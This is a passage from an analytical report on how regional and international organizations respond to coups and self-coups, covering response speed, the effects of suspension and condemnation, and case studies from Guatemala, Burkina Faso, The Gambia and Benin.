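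Hardt's book *Time to React* covers 61 operations, nine fewer than her 2013 article, and reports almost the same average response times, according to a review in The Global Observatory, *New Book Suggests Rigid Norms Delay Crisis Response Times*. The article compares its average response times with how often the ambassadors met.

| Organization | Average time to start an operation, in months | Ambassadors' informal contacts per week | Formal meetings |
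|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | 3.84 | 6.60 | Twice a month |
| OAS | 4.28 | 6.20 | Twice a month |
| OSCE | 4.49 | 6.22 | Once a week |
| European Union | 6.17 | 5.38 | At least twice a week |

Hardt argues that some organizations respond faster because their ambassadors know each other well and so share information sooner. In private, they can reveal how far their instructions let them go, which they would not do on the record. About 85% of the ambassadors said their most important negotiations took place outside formal meetings. When a crisis broke, they phoned a trusted colleague before their own capital about half the time. The EU's ambassadors met formally every other day on average, and one diplomat said that by the evening they wanted to see other people.

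In one of Hardt's examples, Serbia threatened to end the OSCE's mission in Kosovo after Kosovo declared independence in 2008. Serbia's ambassador, who had become friends with a colleague at a regular lunch for women ambassadors, argued against her own government's position, and the mission survived.

The main criticism in The Global Observatory is that Hardt did not control for the kind of operation. Governments will probably think longer about sending a large armed force than about sending a few civilian advisers. If the European Union took on more difficult missions, that alone could make it look slow. The statistical evidence is also fairly weak, because a gap this large between the European Union and the others would appear by chance about one time in twelve if all the organizations were equally fast.

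Hardt's explanation for peace operations does not easily apply to suspensions, even if it is right. The EU ambassadors she interviewed sit on a committee for foreign and security policy, while ministers for European affairs handle Article 7. The gap she measured is a little over two months, far smaller than the difference between two days and eight years. Informal ties are more likely to matter in the first days after a coup, when the African Union's ambassadors have to agree on a text.

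### Whom the rules protect

Presidents and prime ministers have a personal reason to punish coups, since one of them could be the next victim. They have much less reason to punish a colleague who extends his own term, especially if they have done the same or hope to.

Critics called the African Union's predecessor a "trade union of tyrants", and some scholars still see the Union as a club of incumbents. The legal scholar Odinkalu argues that the Union's rule against unconstitutional changes of government was first meant to protect citizens' right to take part in government, but now appears to protect those in power. However, Krösche (2024) argues in *Explaining African Union Conflict and Crisis Interventions* that the Union tries both to solve the continent's problems and to serve its members' rulers, and that neither aim alone explains when it intervenes.

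This explanation is hard to separate from the one about the type of event, because coups are both easy to recognize and frightening to leaders. The Commonwealth and Mercosur help to separate the two explanations.

The Commonwealth, an association made up mostly of former British territories, leaves decisions about coups to a small group of foreign ministers, the Commonwealth Ministerial Action Group. General Pervez Musharraf overthrew Pakistan's elected government on 12 October 1999. The group met six days later, on 18 October (a date supported by Amnesty International's *Pakistan*, 1999), and immediately barred Pakistan from its meetings. According to The Irish Times' *Ministers suspend Pakistan, bar it from special summit*, the group's chairman, Stan Mudenge of Zimbabwe, said that suspension automatically followed a takeover "by military or illegitimate means".

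The Commonwealth responded even faster to the coup in Fiji. Commodore Frank Bainimarama announced at 6 pm on 5 December 2006 that the military had taken over (Lal, *'This Process of Political Readjustment'*). The Commonwealth suspended Fiji three days later, on 8 December, after an emergency meeting in London (Dawn, *Fiji suspended from Commonwealth*).

The same group took longer to act when a ruler already in office seized more power. Musharraf, by then Pakistan's president, imposed emergency rule on 3 November 2007. The ministers met nine days later and gave him ten days to lift it and resign as army chief. When he did neither, they suspended Pakistan on 22 November, according to Dawn's *C’wealth suspends Pakistan’s membership*. The 19-day response was slow for the group but much faster than any African Union response to a self-coup.

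The Commonwealth's *CMAG Suspension History* lists seven suspensions by the Commonwealth Ministerial Action Group (CMAG) between 1995 and 2009, all of governments that soldiers led or had installed. The Commonwealth's heads of government kept one civilian leader's government suspended, that of Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe, which left the organization in 2003. So an organization run by incumbents can punish one of their own, but the Commonwealth suspended civilian governments less often than those that soldiers led or had installed.

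Fiji's neighbours waited far longer than the Commonwealth to act. The Pacific Islands Forum suspended Bainimarama's government on 2 May 2009, almost two and a half years after the coup and three weeks after the regime had scrapped the constitution, according to RNZ (2009). What the neighbours stood to lose from a quarrel with Fiji may explain this delay, though fear of coups does not. Fiji is one of the largest island states in the Forum and hosts its secretariat, whereas most Commonwealth governments had little to do with Fiji.

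### Paraguay, 2012

Paraguay's president lost office without soldiers and by a procedure in the constitution, so the two explanations imply different response times. Organizations should have been slow to respond if they move fast only when a seizure of power is obvious, but quick if presidents move fast to protect other presidents.

A clash between police and landless farmers in Paraguay killed 17 people on 15 June 2012. Six days later the lower house impeached President Fernando Lugo for failing in his duties, and on 22 June the Senate removed him. His accusers offered no evidence, saying the facts were of "public notoriety". The country's electoral court considered the removal legitimate, but the region's human rights commission called it a parody of justice because Lugo had no real chance to defend himself.

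Every other South American president condemned Lugo's removal. On 29 June the presidents of Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay suspended Paraguay from Mercosur's meetings until it held a new presidential election, but did not restrict its trade. *The Deposition of Paraguayan President Fernando Lugo and its repercussions* (2018) describes the reaction as "presidential solidarity". The three presidents were all on the left, like Lugo, which made agreement easier. But Colombia and Chile, whose governments had different politics, also backed Paraguay's suspension from Unasur.

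The presidents also wanted to admit Venezuela, which had been trying to join Mercosur for years and was blocked only by Paraguay's Congress. At the summit where they suspended Paraguay, the other three members agreed to let Venezuela in. *Questioning Paraguay's Suspension from MERCOSUR* argues that they used the democratic clause partly to make this possible and did not complete all the steps in the protocol. Paraguay appealed to Mercosur's tribunal, but the judges rejected the case on procedural grounds without considering whether the suspension was lawful.

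The OAS came to the opposite decision about the same removal. Its Secretary General, José Miguel Insulza, visited Paraguay from 1 to 3 July, according to MercoPress (2012), and a week later advised against suspension.

| Organization | Event | Response | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth | Coup in Pakistan, 12 October 1999 | Suspension, 18 October 1999 | 6 |
| Commonwealth | Coup in Fiji, 5 December 2006 | Suspension, 8 December 2006 | 3 |
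| Pacific Islands Forum | The same coup in Fiji | Suspension, 2 May 2009 | 879 |
| Commonwealth | Emergency rule in Pakistan, 3 November 2007 | Suspension, 22 November 2007 | 19 |
| Mercosur | Removal of Lugo, 22 June 2012 | Suspension, 29 June 2012 | 7 |
| OAS | The same removal of Lugo | Advice against suspension, 10 July 2012 | 18 |

On balance, Paraguay supports the explanation based on leaders' interests. Presidents reacted to a legally doubtful impeachment about as fast as they had to the Honduran coup, though the argument that they wanted to admit Venezuela to Mercosur makes their motives harder to judge. Solidarity among presidents was not enough to produce the same response in the OAS, which has a larger and more divided membership.

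### The case for taking longer

Insulza, the OAS chief, opposed suspending Paraguay partly because he expected it to affect the country's dealings with other regional institutions and harm its economy, according to AS/COA's *After Lugo’s Impeachment, Paraguay Faces Tensions with Neighbors*. In IOL's *OAS chief opposes Paraguay suspension*, he said it would cause "unnecessary suffering" without making the country's institutions more democratic. He proposed a mission to encourage dialogue and monitor the election due in April 2013. Paraguay held that election on time, which was also the condition for its return to Mercosur.

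A hasty suspension can hurt the organization as well. LatinNews' *Lugo impeachment creates an institutional crisis in Mercosur* (2012) suggested that Mercosur might have damaged itself more than Paraguay by rushing to admit Venezuela as it suspended Paraguay. Saeed and Weldemariam's *Unconstitutional Change After Constitutional Breakdown* points out that the African Union's suspension of Sudan after the 2021 coup later made it harder for the Union to deal directly with the people whose agreement any peace settlement would need.

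It can also be unclear whether a takeover is a coup. In Madagascar in October 2025, an elite army unit sided with young protesters, and President Andry Rajoelina fled. The constitutional court declared the presidency vacant and gave power to the unit's colonel, Michael Randrianirina, as protesters celebrated. The African Union suspended the country anyway, but the Southern African Development Community, the regional bloc, declined to. The African Union was probably right, because a court's approval proves little when soldiers already control the capital, but it had almost no time to hear the other side.

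In *A Decade of Popular Uprisings in Africa (2011–2021)*, Ndiloseh (2024) studied nine countries where mass protests preceded a change of leader, often with the army's help. She found that the African Union had no consistent way of handling these uprisings and relied on "piecemeal, knee-jerk" judgments. A rule is hard to write because banning every irregular change would protect dictators from their own citizens, while a loose exception for uprisings would encourage soldiers to wait for a large protest and then claim to act for the crowd. Ndiloseh recommends clearer rules and closer attention to leaders who remove their term limits. Clearer rules would also help the African Union respond faster, since ambassadors could settle the principle before the next crisis.

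How long an organization should wait depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that an event really is an illegitimate seizure, *D* the harm from responding late if it is, and *W* the harm from a wrongful suspension if it is not. Suspending at once is better than waiting when

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently *p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

If a wrongful suspension would do a quarter as much harm as a late response, the organization should act once it is more than 20% sure. If it would do four times as much harm, the organization should wait until it is more than 80% sure. Nobody can measure either harm precisely, but the African Union has reason to act on less evidence than the European Union because its suspensions do less direct harm. The European Union's need for more evidence does not justify eight years of hearings on Hungary, since more time is useful only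 while it produces new information.

Organizations can also reduce *W* by making the first step easy to reverse. In 1999, Commonwealth ministers barred Pakistan from meetings within a week of the coup and arranged to send four ministers to Islamabad by the end of the month. They left formal suspension to the heads of government, who were due to meet in November. The OAS's Democratic Charter has no provisional suspension, and lifting a suspension imposed by mistake would take another two-thirds vote.

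## Does suspension or condemnation change what happens next?

Coup leaders who face foreign condemnation tend to lose power sooner, but their countries do not necessarily become more democratic. Suspension hurts a government's standing with investors and makes further sanctions more likely, but the most detailed statistical test found no effect on democracy. In Africa, most of the soldiers who took power from 2020 onwards kept it through years of suspension. The African Union has readmitted two countries whose coup leaders had since won elections.

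### How long coup leaders last and how they govern

Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018), in *Even Generals Need Friends*, combined records of how domestic and foreign actors reacted to coups with new data on how long each coup leader stayed in power. They expected hostile reactions to shorten a leader's rule, and found that international responses had a "profound influence" on how long leaders lasted, especially when the responses came from powerful actors. They also found tentative evidence that individual states' reactions mattered most during the Cold War and international organizations' reactions mattered most afterwards.

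A new ruler may need foreign money and recognition to keep other officers loyal. If those officers see donors leaving, they may decide that the country, or at least the army, would do better under someone else, though the replacement may well be another officer.

In *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*, Thyne and Hitch (2020) argue that a coup leader with support from democracies has a reason to hold elections, both to keep that support and to gain legitimacy at home. A condemned leader has less to gain from elections and is more likely to turn to authoritarian rule to survive. Their results indicate that foreign reactions help determine how democratic a country becomes after a coup.

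American politicians had this argument in 2013, after Egypt's army removed President Morsi. Senators John McCain and Lindsey Graham wanted to stop aid to Egypt, while leading members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee wanted to continue it because it gave the United States influence. One of those members, Eliot Engel, expected Egypt's generals to respond to a cutoff by asking "why do we have to listen to you?" President Barack Obama avoided the word "coup", since using it would have required him to suspend aid under US law. The aid continued, and Egypt did not return to democracy. Support gives a coup leader a reason to hold fair elections only if the leader believes that the support depends on holding them.

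The two findings are compatible because a leader's fall and a country's return to democracy are different outcomes. The figures below are invented and show two groups of 100 coup leaders five years after they took power.

| Situation after five years | Condemned leaders | Supported leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced by an elected government | 20 | 35 |
| Replaced by another unelected ruler | 40 | 10 |
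| Still in power after a competitive election | 5 | 30 |
| Still in power without one | 35 | 25 |

In this example, 60 of the condemned leaders have fallen, compared with 45 of the supported ones. But only 25 of the condemned leaders' countries have a government chosen in a competitive election, compared with 65 of the supported leaders' countries. An organization that mainly wants to stop coup leaders from enjoying power might therefore condemn them, while one that mainly wants an early election might support them.

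### Which coups attract condemnation

Both findings could be misleading if organizations tend to condemn coups that would have turned out differently from others anyway. Shannon, in *The International Community's Reaction to Coups*, found that coups against democracies and coups in wealthy countries draw more foreign reaction. Such coups may also meet more resistance at home from voters whose government has been overthrown and from businesses that stand to lose money.

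Another invented example shows how large the resulting error could be. Suppose there are 100 shaky coups and 100 secure ones, and that 60% of the shaky coups and 20% of the secure ones collapse within three years. Foreign condemnation has no effect on either kind, but organizations condemn 80 of the shaky coups and only 40 of the secure ones. Among the 120 condemned coups, 56 collapse, or 47%. Among the other 80, 24 collapse, or 30%. Condemnation seems to raise the chance of collapse by 17 percentage points, but the whole difference arises because organizations condemn shaky coups more often.

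The same problem affects the finding about democracy, since foreign democracies naturally support officers who already seem likely to hold elections. Public protest could also explain part of the pattern. Dahl and a co-author found that coups are more likely to lead towards democracy when large numbers of people mobilize, and otherwise tend to strengthen autocracy. Protesters may also persuade foreign governments to give a coup a chance.

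Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as wealth and earlier levels of democracy, but not for an ambassador's private view that a junta won't last. The African Union's record is less affected by this bias because the Union suspends almost every coup government. But that leaves very few unsuspended coup governments for comparison, and the best-known one, Chad's, escaped suspension because of its military importance.

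### What suspension costs a government

The most detailed figures on suspension come from *The Reputational Consequences of IO Membership Suspension for Democratic Backsliding*, a draft study by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024). They counted 104 suspensions by international organizations between 1939 and 2022, more than half of them for democratic backsliding, which in their study includes coups. They then checked how each country's political risk rating changed, using scores that a commercial service sells to investors.

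A coup frightens investors even if no organization responds, so the researchers controlled for coups, flawed elections and other violations, and compared each country with itself over time. Suspension was associated with a fall of 2.7 points on a 100-point scale where higher scores mean less risk. This is a modest drop, equal to 18% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary. A narrower score for investment conditions also fell, but that result did not hold up in a second model, which first estimated which countries were likely to break the rules.

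Suspension hurt poorer countries more, as it did countries between democracy and autocracy. Suspensions had no measurable effect on the risk score when most of the organization's other members were autocracies. Many African Union members are not democracies, so a suspension by the African Union may worry investors less than one by the European Union.

Sanctions by the United Nations and others were also more likely after a suspension. In April 2012 the African Union and ECOWAS suspended Guinea-Bissau after a coup, and UN sanctions followed in May. This pattern supports the idea that suspension works partly as a signal to organizations with more to withhold, but those organizations may have been reacting to the coup itself rather than to the suspension.

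But the researchers found no improvement in democracy, no shorter wait for the next election and no reduction in civil war. Human rights were worse in suspended countries, probably because conditions were already deteriorating. These results are less reliable than those on risk scores because they come from comparing different countries, and suspended countries are usually in more trouble than others. A small benefit could easily go unnoticed in such a comparison. Still, the results are evidence against any large effect from suspension alone.

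Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also conclude in *Exit from International Organizations* (2025) that losing membership rights harms a state's reputation. They told Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026) that most states that leave or lose their seat eventually return. In the draft study, they cite governments' angry reactions as further evidence that suspension hurts. Greece's military rulers, for instance, left the Council of Europe in 1969 before its members could vote to suspend them. Greece rejoined in 1974, after the junta fell.

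Some governments withdraw from the organization altogether. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left ECOWAS in January 2025, after it had punished all three for coups. The Cambridge Blog describes such withdrawals as doubling down. Once a government has left, the organization can no longer offer to restore its seat in return for an election.

Flinchum (2022), in *Staying Compliant or Staying in Office?*, found that governments that came to power in coups sent more troops to peacekeeping missions if they had received negative international signals. Peacekeeping may help them regain foreign goodwill, and it keeps some soldiers busy far from the capital. Condemnation can therefore change how a government behaves without leading to earlier elections.

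None of these studies shows whether a fast response works better than a slow one. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas used yearly data, in which a suspension after two days looks the same as one after two months. To test speed separately from severity, researchers would need cases in which organizations imposed similar penalties after different delays. The African Union has few such cases, and its slower suspensions since 2020 were mostly in the Sahel, where war and disputes between neighbouring countries also affected what happened next.

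### Who governed after the suspensions

The African Union imposed seven suspensions for coups between 2020 and 2023. Three had ended by April 2026.

| Suspension | How long it lasted | Who governed at the end, or at the date given | What the soldiers conceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali, 2020 | About 2 months | A civilian interim president, with the coup leader as vice-president | A mixed civilian and military government |
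| Mali, 2021 | 4 years 10 months by April 2026 | The military | An election timetable, which they did not keep |
| Guinea, 2021 | More than 4 years | The coup leader, as elected president | A referendum and an election |
| Sudan, 2021 | 5 years by October 2026 | The general who led the coup | No handover to civilians |
| Burkina Faso, 2022 | More than 4 years by April 2026 | The military, after a second coup | An election timetable, which they did not keep |
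| Niger, 2023 | More than 2½ years by April 2026 | The general who took power in the coup | No timetable agreed with the Union by March 2025 |
| Gabon, 2023 | At least 19 months | The coup leader, as elected president | An election |

Mali's first suspension looked like a success when it ended, but the vice-president, Colonel Assimi Goïta, removed the interim president seven months later. The soldiers did not clearly give up power in any of the seven cases.

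Gabon's coup leader, General Brice Oligui Nguema, won the presidential election of 12 April 2025 with about 90% of the vote. The African Union then lifted Gabon's suspension, although its charter barred him from standing. The same happened in Guinea, but it took longer. Voters approved a constitution in a referendum that allowed members of the junta to run and lengthened the presidential term. The coup leader, Mamadi Doumbouya, won the election at the end of December 2025, and Guinea regained its seat within weeks.

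Dersso and Shewadeg (2025) argue in *Coup d'état continues to surge* that such readmissions restore the incentive to stage coups, because coup leaders gain recognition as legitimate presidents. They accept that the Union may be unable to enforce the ban in every case, but say it should at least have reaffirmed the rule when it readmitted Gabon. They trace the problem to the Union's leniency towards Chad, but it goes back at least to 2014, when the Union readmitted Egypt weeks after Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general who had removed Morsi, won the presidency.

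The prospect of readmission can give a junta a reason to hold an election. Hosoi studied the Union's responses to coups since 2007 and found that it lifted sanctions only after a civilian-led transition or an election, which he considers more consistent than critics acknowledge. But if an election is enough regardless of who runs, soldiers can meet the condition without leaving power.

Outside pressure to hold elections seems to have achieved more in the 1990s than it has recently. In *Putsch for Democracy*, Goemans and Marinov (2008) found that most successful coups before 1990 left their leaders durably in power, whereas most of those between 1991 and 2001 led to competitive elections within five years. They credit outside pressure after the end of the Cold War, though domestic demands for democracy were also growing then. Of the seven African countries that had coups between 2020 and 2023,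 including Chad, three had held presidential elections by April 2026, and the coup leader won each time.

Competition among foreign powers may explain part of the change. Lendzoumbou (2025), in *Aid sanctions and constitutional order*, examined 35 coups in 19 African countries between 1990 and 2023. The United States applied aid sanctions in 83% of cases and France in 40%. Sanctions worked best when a domestic opposition and the regional organization also pressed the junta, and the junta had few other sources of help. They failed when the junta could exploit divisions among donors or turn to Russia for military support and China for business.

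Mali and Burkina Faso both agreed on election timetables with the African Union and then postponed the elections on their own authority. ECOWAS had already lifted its economic sanctions on Mali in July 2022, after its military rulers promised to hold the presidential election by February 2024. A promised election is therefore a weak concession if organizations lift the penalty before the vote.

Guinea-Bissau's soldiers were still in power a year after their November 2025 coup, under General Horta N'Tam. *Guinée-Bissau : un an après le putsch, les militaires verrouillent le pouvoir* (Ndong, 2026) reports growing repression. It describes the promised elections as postponed indefinitely, although the soldiers had earlier postponed them only until November 2028.

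Suspended governments seem to want their seats back. In October 2026 Sudan's foreign minister, Mohi-Eddin Salem, told the state news agency that the African Union had acted hastily and was "the biggest loser", according to allAfrica. Sudan's ruler, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, had raised the suspension with the Union's chairman days earlier. Salem argued that the suspension had no legal basis because the civilian prime minister whom the army had overthrown later resigned. But after five years without a seat, Burhan's government was still asking the Union to change its position and was not offering to hand over power.

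### Talks without coercion

A suspended government cannot take part in formal meetings of the African Union's Peace and Security Council, even when the Council is discussing its country. Several suspended governments complained that they never got a hearing, so in April 2023 the Council began informal consultations with Burkina Faso, Guinea, Mali and Sudan. It later included the other suspended countries. Ambassadors held the eighteenth round of these consultations on 27 February 2026.

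These talks have a legal basis, since the Union's charter requires it to keep diplomatic contact with suspended members. They also filled a practical gap, because the work of the Union's envoy had stalled and some juntas would not let Union officials into the country. According to the Institute for Security Studies, some diplomats involved said the meetings allowed franker discussion and gave the Council better information about each country's plans.

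But the Institute found that the meetings did not get the soldiers to keep their promises. The ambassadors told their governments what the Council wanted, and the governments ignored it. The Sahel's military rulers said the talks should be about security and elections could wait. The Institute for Security Studies' *Dealing with coup transitions competently and with consistency* notes that Burkina Faso, Guinea and Mali all extended their transitions without consulting the Union.

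The Institute concludes that dialogue needs coercion behind it, and points to earlier crises, such as Gambia's in 2017, in which West African governments combined talks with a military threat. The evidence since 2020 is less clear. *Why aren't sanctions preventing coups in Africa?* (Soumahoro 2023), by a researcher at the same institute, reports that ECOWAS imposed economic sanctions after two-thirds of recent coups. The sanctions did not restore elected government either. In Mali and Niger, broad sanctions hurt ordinary people and helped the soldiers win support as defenders of the nation, while some neighbours kept cooperating with the juntas. The record shows that talks alone achieved little, but it does not show that any kind of coercion would have achieved more.

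### Does suspension deter the next coup?

Defenders of suspension can accept most of this and still support the policy. Even if suspension doesn't change what the soldiers already in power do, it might discourage officers elsewhere who are thinking about a coup. This effect would be hard to detect, because nobody records coups that officers decided not to attempt.

The best evidence for deterrence comes from *Do democracy clauses matter?* (Genna and Hiroi 2015), which compared 40 regional organizations and found that rules requiring members to be democratic reduced both coups and backsliding. Genna and Hiroi argue that a formal rule makes it easier for governments to agree on a response and gives them a justification for interfering. But governments that accept such a rule may already be the ones least at risk of a coup. In a later study of 40 organizations, Hiroi and Genna (2023) found that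 economic inequality between member states also lowered the risk of coups, especially where no treaty obliged members to keep their domestic politics stable. They argue that a country with a dominant economy has its own reasons to keep its neighbours stable.

Africa's coup rate also seems at first to support deterrence. The table shows Soumahoro's averages, and its last row adds the eleven coups that Dersso and Shewadeg count from 2020 to the end of 2025.

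| Period | Coups per year in Africa |
|---|---|
| 1960–1989 | 2.2 |
| 1990s | 1.6 |
| 2000–2019 | 0.8 |
| 2020–2025 | 1.8 |

Soumahoro credits the zero-tolerance policy for the decline. But the first fall came before the Lomé Declaration of 2000, when there was no such policy. The second, larger fall fits the argument, though African countries were also changing in other ways. The rise after 2019 is harder to explain, since the African Union was still suspending almost every coup government.

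Dersso and Shewadeg would answer that suspension stopped deterring officers because the Union became too lenient. The order of events supports this only in part. The Union readmitted Gabon in 2025, after nine of the eleven coups had happened, so that decision cannot have encouraged those nine. Chad's exemption in May 2021 might have influenced some of the later plotters. But Egypt's readmission under Sisi in 2014 should have encouraged officers in the same way as Gabon's, and coups stayed rare for several more years.

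A simple calculation suggests why suspension on its own may deter few officers. Let *q* be the chance that a coup succeeds, *V* the value of power to its leader, *S* the cost of foreign penalties if it succeeds and *F* the cost of failure, which may be prison or death. The coup is worth attempting, on average, if

*q* × (*V* − *S*) > (1 − *q*) × *F*.

About half of coups succeed, so *q* is about one half and the condition becomes *V* − *S* > *F*. If an officer values power at 100 and would lose 80 by failing, the penalties must exceed 20 to stop the attempt. Suspension from the African Union may fall well short of that. A reliable ban on becoming president would matter more because it would reduce the value of taking power, but this is the part of the charter that the Union has not enforced.

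The threat of suspension is also weaker when a country is already suspended. When Captain Ibrahim Traoré carried out Burkina Faso's second coup of 2022, the African Union had already suspended the country.

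## How long can a seizure still be reversed from outside?

Outside pressure can usually help defeat a coup only in the first few days, because the army officers who decide its outcome choose sides quickly. Foreign troops can reverse a coup much later, as when a US-led force returned Haiti's elected president to office three years after his overthrow. Democratic backsliding takes longer to become permanent, and many countries have recovered from it after several years.

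### How officers choose sides

Soldiers who start a coup seldom control the whole army, so their success depends on what the rest of it does. In *Seizing Power*, which draws on a database of coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. He argues that firepower and popularity usually don't decide the outcome. An officer who picks the losing side may face prison or execution, and a divided army may start a civil war, so most officers want to join whichever side is going to win. According to War on the Rocks, most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their decision.

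Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain before it is. They bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them, a tactic Singh calls "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. The bluff can work because people on the spot can hardly tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes. A television broadcast helps the plotters because every garrison hears the same claim at once and knows that the others have heard it too.

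A hypothetical example shows why the timing of an outside threat matters. Suppose a capital has ten garrison commanders, two of whom start a coup. The third will join once two have joined, the fourth once three have, and so on, until all ten have joined. If a neighbouring country's threat makes the third commander wait for four others instead of two, the coup stops at two commanders. If the threat comes after six have joined, and makes the seventh wait for eight instead of six, the coup stops at six, which may be enough to hold the capital.

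If Singh is right, outsiders can help defeat a coup without sending troops, provided that officers hear an outside threat and believe it before they commit themselves.

### What the seven-day rule measures

Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. This threshold fits Singh's account fairly well, since a week gives most officers time to choose a side. But it is a convention for sorting cases, taken from earlier studies going back to 1973, and does not measure when a ruler becomes hard to remove. Powell and Thyne considered requiring instead that the plotters install a government of their own choosing, but rejected this because researchers can seldom know what plotters want. The leaders of Mauritania's 2005 coup, for instance, held elections and barred soldiers from standing.

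The length of the window is hard to estimate from past cases. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, reports that only about half of the 491 coup attempts since 1950 succeeded, so a coup that collapses after a foreign threat might have collapsed anyway. A successful reversal gives only a minimum length for the window, because pressure that worked on the sixth day might also have worked on the twentieth. Pressure that fails may have come too late or been too weak to work at any time.

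### Guatemala, 1993

President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala attempted a self-coup on 25 May 1993 with a decree that dissolved Congress, removed the judges of the two highest courts and suspended individual rights. The Constitutional Court declared the decree unconstitutional the same day, without waiting for anyone to bring a case. It then ordered the ministers of defence and the interior to help enforce its ruling, according to Larios Hernández in *The Court as a Stronghold for Democracy*.

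Foreign governments moved almost as fast. The United States cut off economic aid within four days and threatened to end Guatemala's preferential access to the American market, according to the Center for Global Development. The European Community suspended its aid a day later, and Japan followed within days. The trade threat worried exporters, who had sold about $200 million of goods to the United States the year before. Washington also seemed close to carrying it out. The Christian Science Monitor's *Guatemalans and US Put Pressure On President to Restore Democracy* reported that the White House was already due to announce a decision on Guatemala's labour practices on 1 June.

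On 31 May, six days after the decree, the defence minister announced that Serrano had stepped down. The army then tried to install the vice-president, Gustavo Espina. Guatemalans protested, and the United States repeated its trade threat. On 5 June, eleven days after the self-coup began, Congress instead chose Ramiro de León Carpio as president.

Accounts differ on why Serrano's seizure of power failed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Democracy Wins a Round in Guatemala* argues that foreign condemnation and the threat of sanctions encouraged his opponents and eventually turned the armed forces against him. Larios Hernández, a legal adviser at the Constitutional Court, credits public opposition and the support of the army and business for the court's ruling, and does not mention foreign pressure. Both accounts can be right, since business leaders had export markets to lose and the army had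 to decide whether Serrano could survive without them.

The army had motives besides defending democracy. *The Coup Was Military, After All*, a 1993 commentary in the Los Angeles Times, described Serrano's removal as another stage of the coup. The army's attempt to install Espina supports that view, and also fits Singh's account of officers abandoning a leader who looks likely to lose. In Peru a year earlier, the army had stood by President Fujimori, and his self-coup succeeded. Guatemala is still the best evidence that fast outside pressure can help reverse a seizure, because the threat to trade arrived while the army was still undecided.

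### Burkina Faso, 2015

On 16 September 2015, Burkina Faso's presidential guard took interim president Michel Kafando and his prime minister hostage. General Gilbert Diendéré, an ally of former president Blaise Compaoré, took charge. According to ACLED, which records political violence, protests spread across the country while ECOWAS negotiated.

The ECOWAS mediators proposed a 13-point compromise that would have let excluded members of Compaoré's party stand in the coming elections. Africa Is a Country's *Thirteen propositions* (2015) argues that the compromise would have completely changed the course of the transition. The head of the interim parliament rejected it at once, Kafando had serious reservations, and civil society leaders called it shameful.

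This public rejection brought the regular army to the capital, Africa Is a Country reports. On the morning of 22 September, the army's chief of staff gave the presidential guard an ultimatum. The two forces made a deal overnight to avoid a battle, and Kafando was back in office on 23 September. Daily Maverick (2015) reported that African leaders met in the country to help with the handover. Diendéré had held power for about a week, which is almost exactly Powell and Thyne's dividing line.

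In Burkina Faso, the military threat that mattered came from the country's own army, and the outsiders' main proposal would have rewarded the plotters. The Institute for Security Studies nevertheless lists the country among the cases in which dialogue and a military threat worked well together. The African Union's suspension and sanctions may have weakened Diendéré's position, but protesters and regular soldiers were probably more important. Their role also shows that Singh's model, which centres on the military, leaves out some of what can change officers' expectations.

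### The Gambia, December 2016 to January 2017

President Yahya Jammeh of The Gambia lost the election of 1 December 2016 to Adama Barrow and conceded defeat on television, but withdrew his concession a week later. The dates below come from Hartmann's *ECOWAS and the Restoration of Democracy in The Gambia* (2017) and Global Observatory's *A New African Model of Coercion?* (2017).

| Date | Event | Days since Jammeh rejected the result |
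|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2016 | Jammeh rejects the result | 0 |
| 12 December | The African Union threatens "all necessary measures" | 3 |
| 17 December | ECOWAS makes the same threat and puts troops on alert | 8 |
| 13 January 2017 | Talks between Jammeh and Nigeria's president fail | 35 |
| 17 January | ECOWAS tells Jammeh to leave by the 19th | 39 |
| 19 January | Barrow takes the oath in Senegal, and troops enter The Gambia | 41 |
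| 21 January | Jammeh goes into exile | 43 |

Jammeh's legal term ended on 18 January, so he overstayed it by only a few days. Leaders who try to stay beyond their term usually succeed. Zhu counts 110 such attempts since 1945, of which 87 succeeded. Leaders who extend their rule this way also tend to last longer than those who take power in coups. But everyone knows in advance when a term ends, which gives outsiders time to prepare.

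ECOWAS used that time, authorizing force 33 days before Barrow's inauguration. A decision a week or two later would still have left time to assemble the troops. Hartmann finds that Jammeh's government accepted defeat only when an invasion became credible. By then the army chief had declared his loyalty to Barrow, as Singh's theory would predict once one side was clearly going to win.

Gambian voters and election officials made the reversal possible by giving outsiders a clear winner to support, but Hartmann doubts that they could have removed Jammeh without outside help. Conditions were also unusually good for outside force. About 7,000 foreign troops faced an army of roughly 1,000 at most, with some 350 of its soldiers abroad on peacekeeping duty. Senegal, whose government had long disliked Jammeh, surrounds the country on land, and he had no powerful ally. Hartmann and Global Observatory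 doubt that the same combination will often occur elsewhere.

The legal case for intervention was weaker. The UN Security Council supported ECOWAS's efforts to get the election result respected, "by political means first", but did not explicitly authorize force. Global Observatory notes that the earlier threats might have been illegal, since international law gives no general right to invade a country to restore democracy. If ECOWAS had waited for explicit authorization, Jammeh would have had more time to rebuild support in the army.

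Jammeh was also allowed to leave comfortably for Equatorial Guinea, where he faced no prosecution, and to take most of his belongings. According to Hartmann, many observers think he had rejected the result because he feared prosecution. Two days before he rejected it, a leading member of Barrow's coalition had told a newspaper that the new government would put him on trial within a year. If those observers are right, a promise of safe exile in the first week might have prevented the crisis, though it would have denied his victims justice.

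### Benin, 7 December 2025

Early on 7 December 2025, about a hundred mutineers with armoured vehicles attacked the residence of Benin's president, Patrice Talon. The presidential guard drove them off after 45 minutes of heavy fighting, according to Benin Web TV. The soldiers then went to the state television station and announced that they had removed Talon. Other units joined the government's side during the day, and the mutineers retreated to a base in a residential part of Cotonou, the country's largest city.

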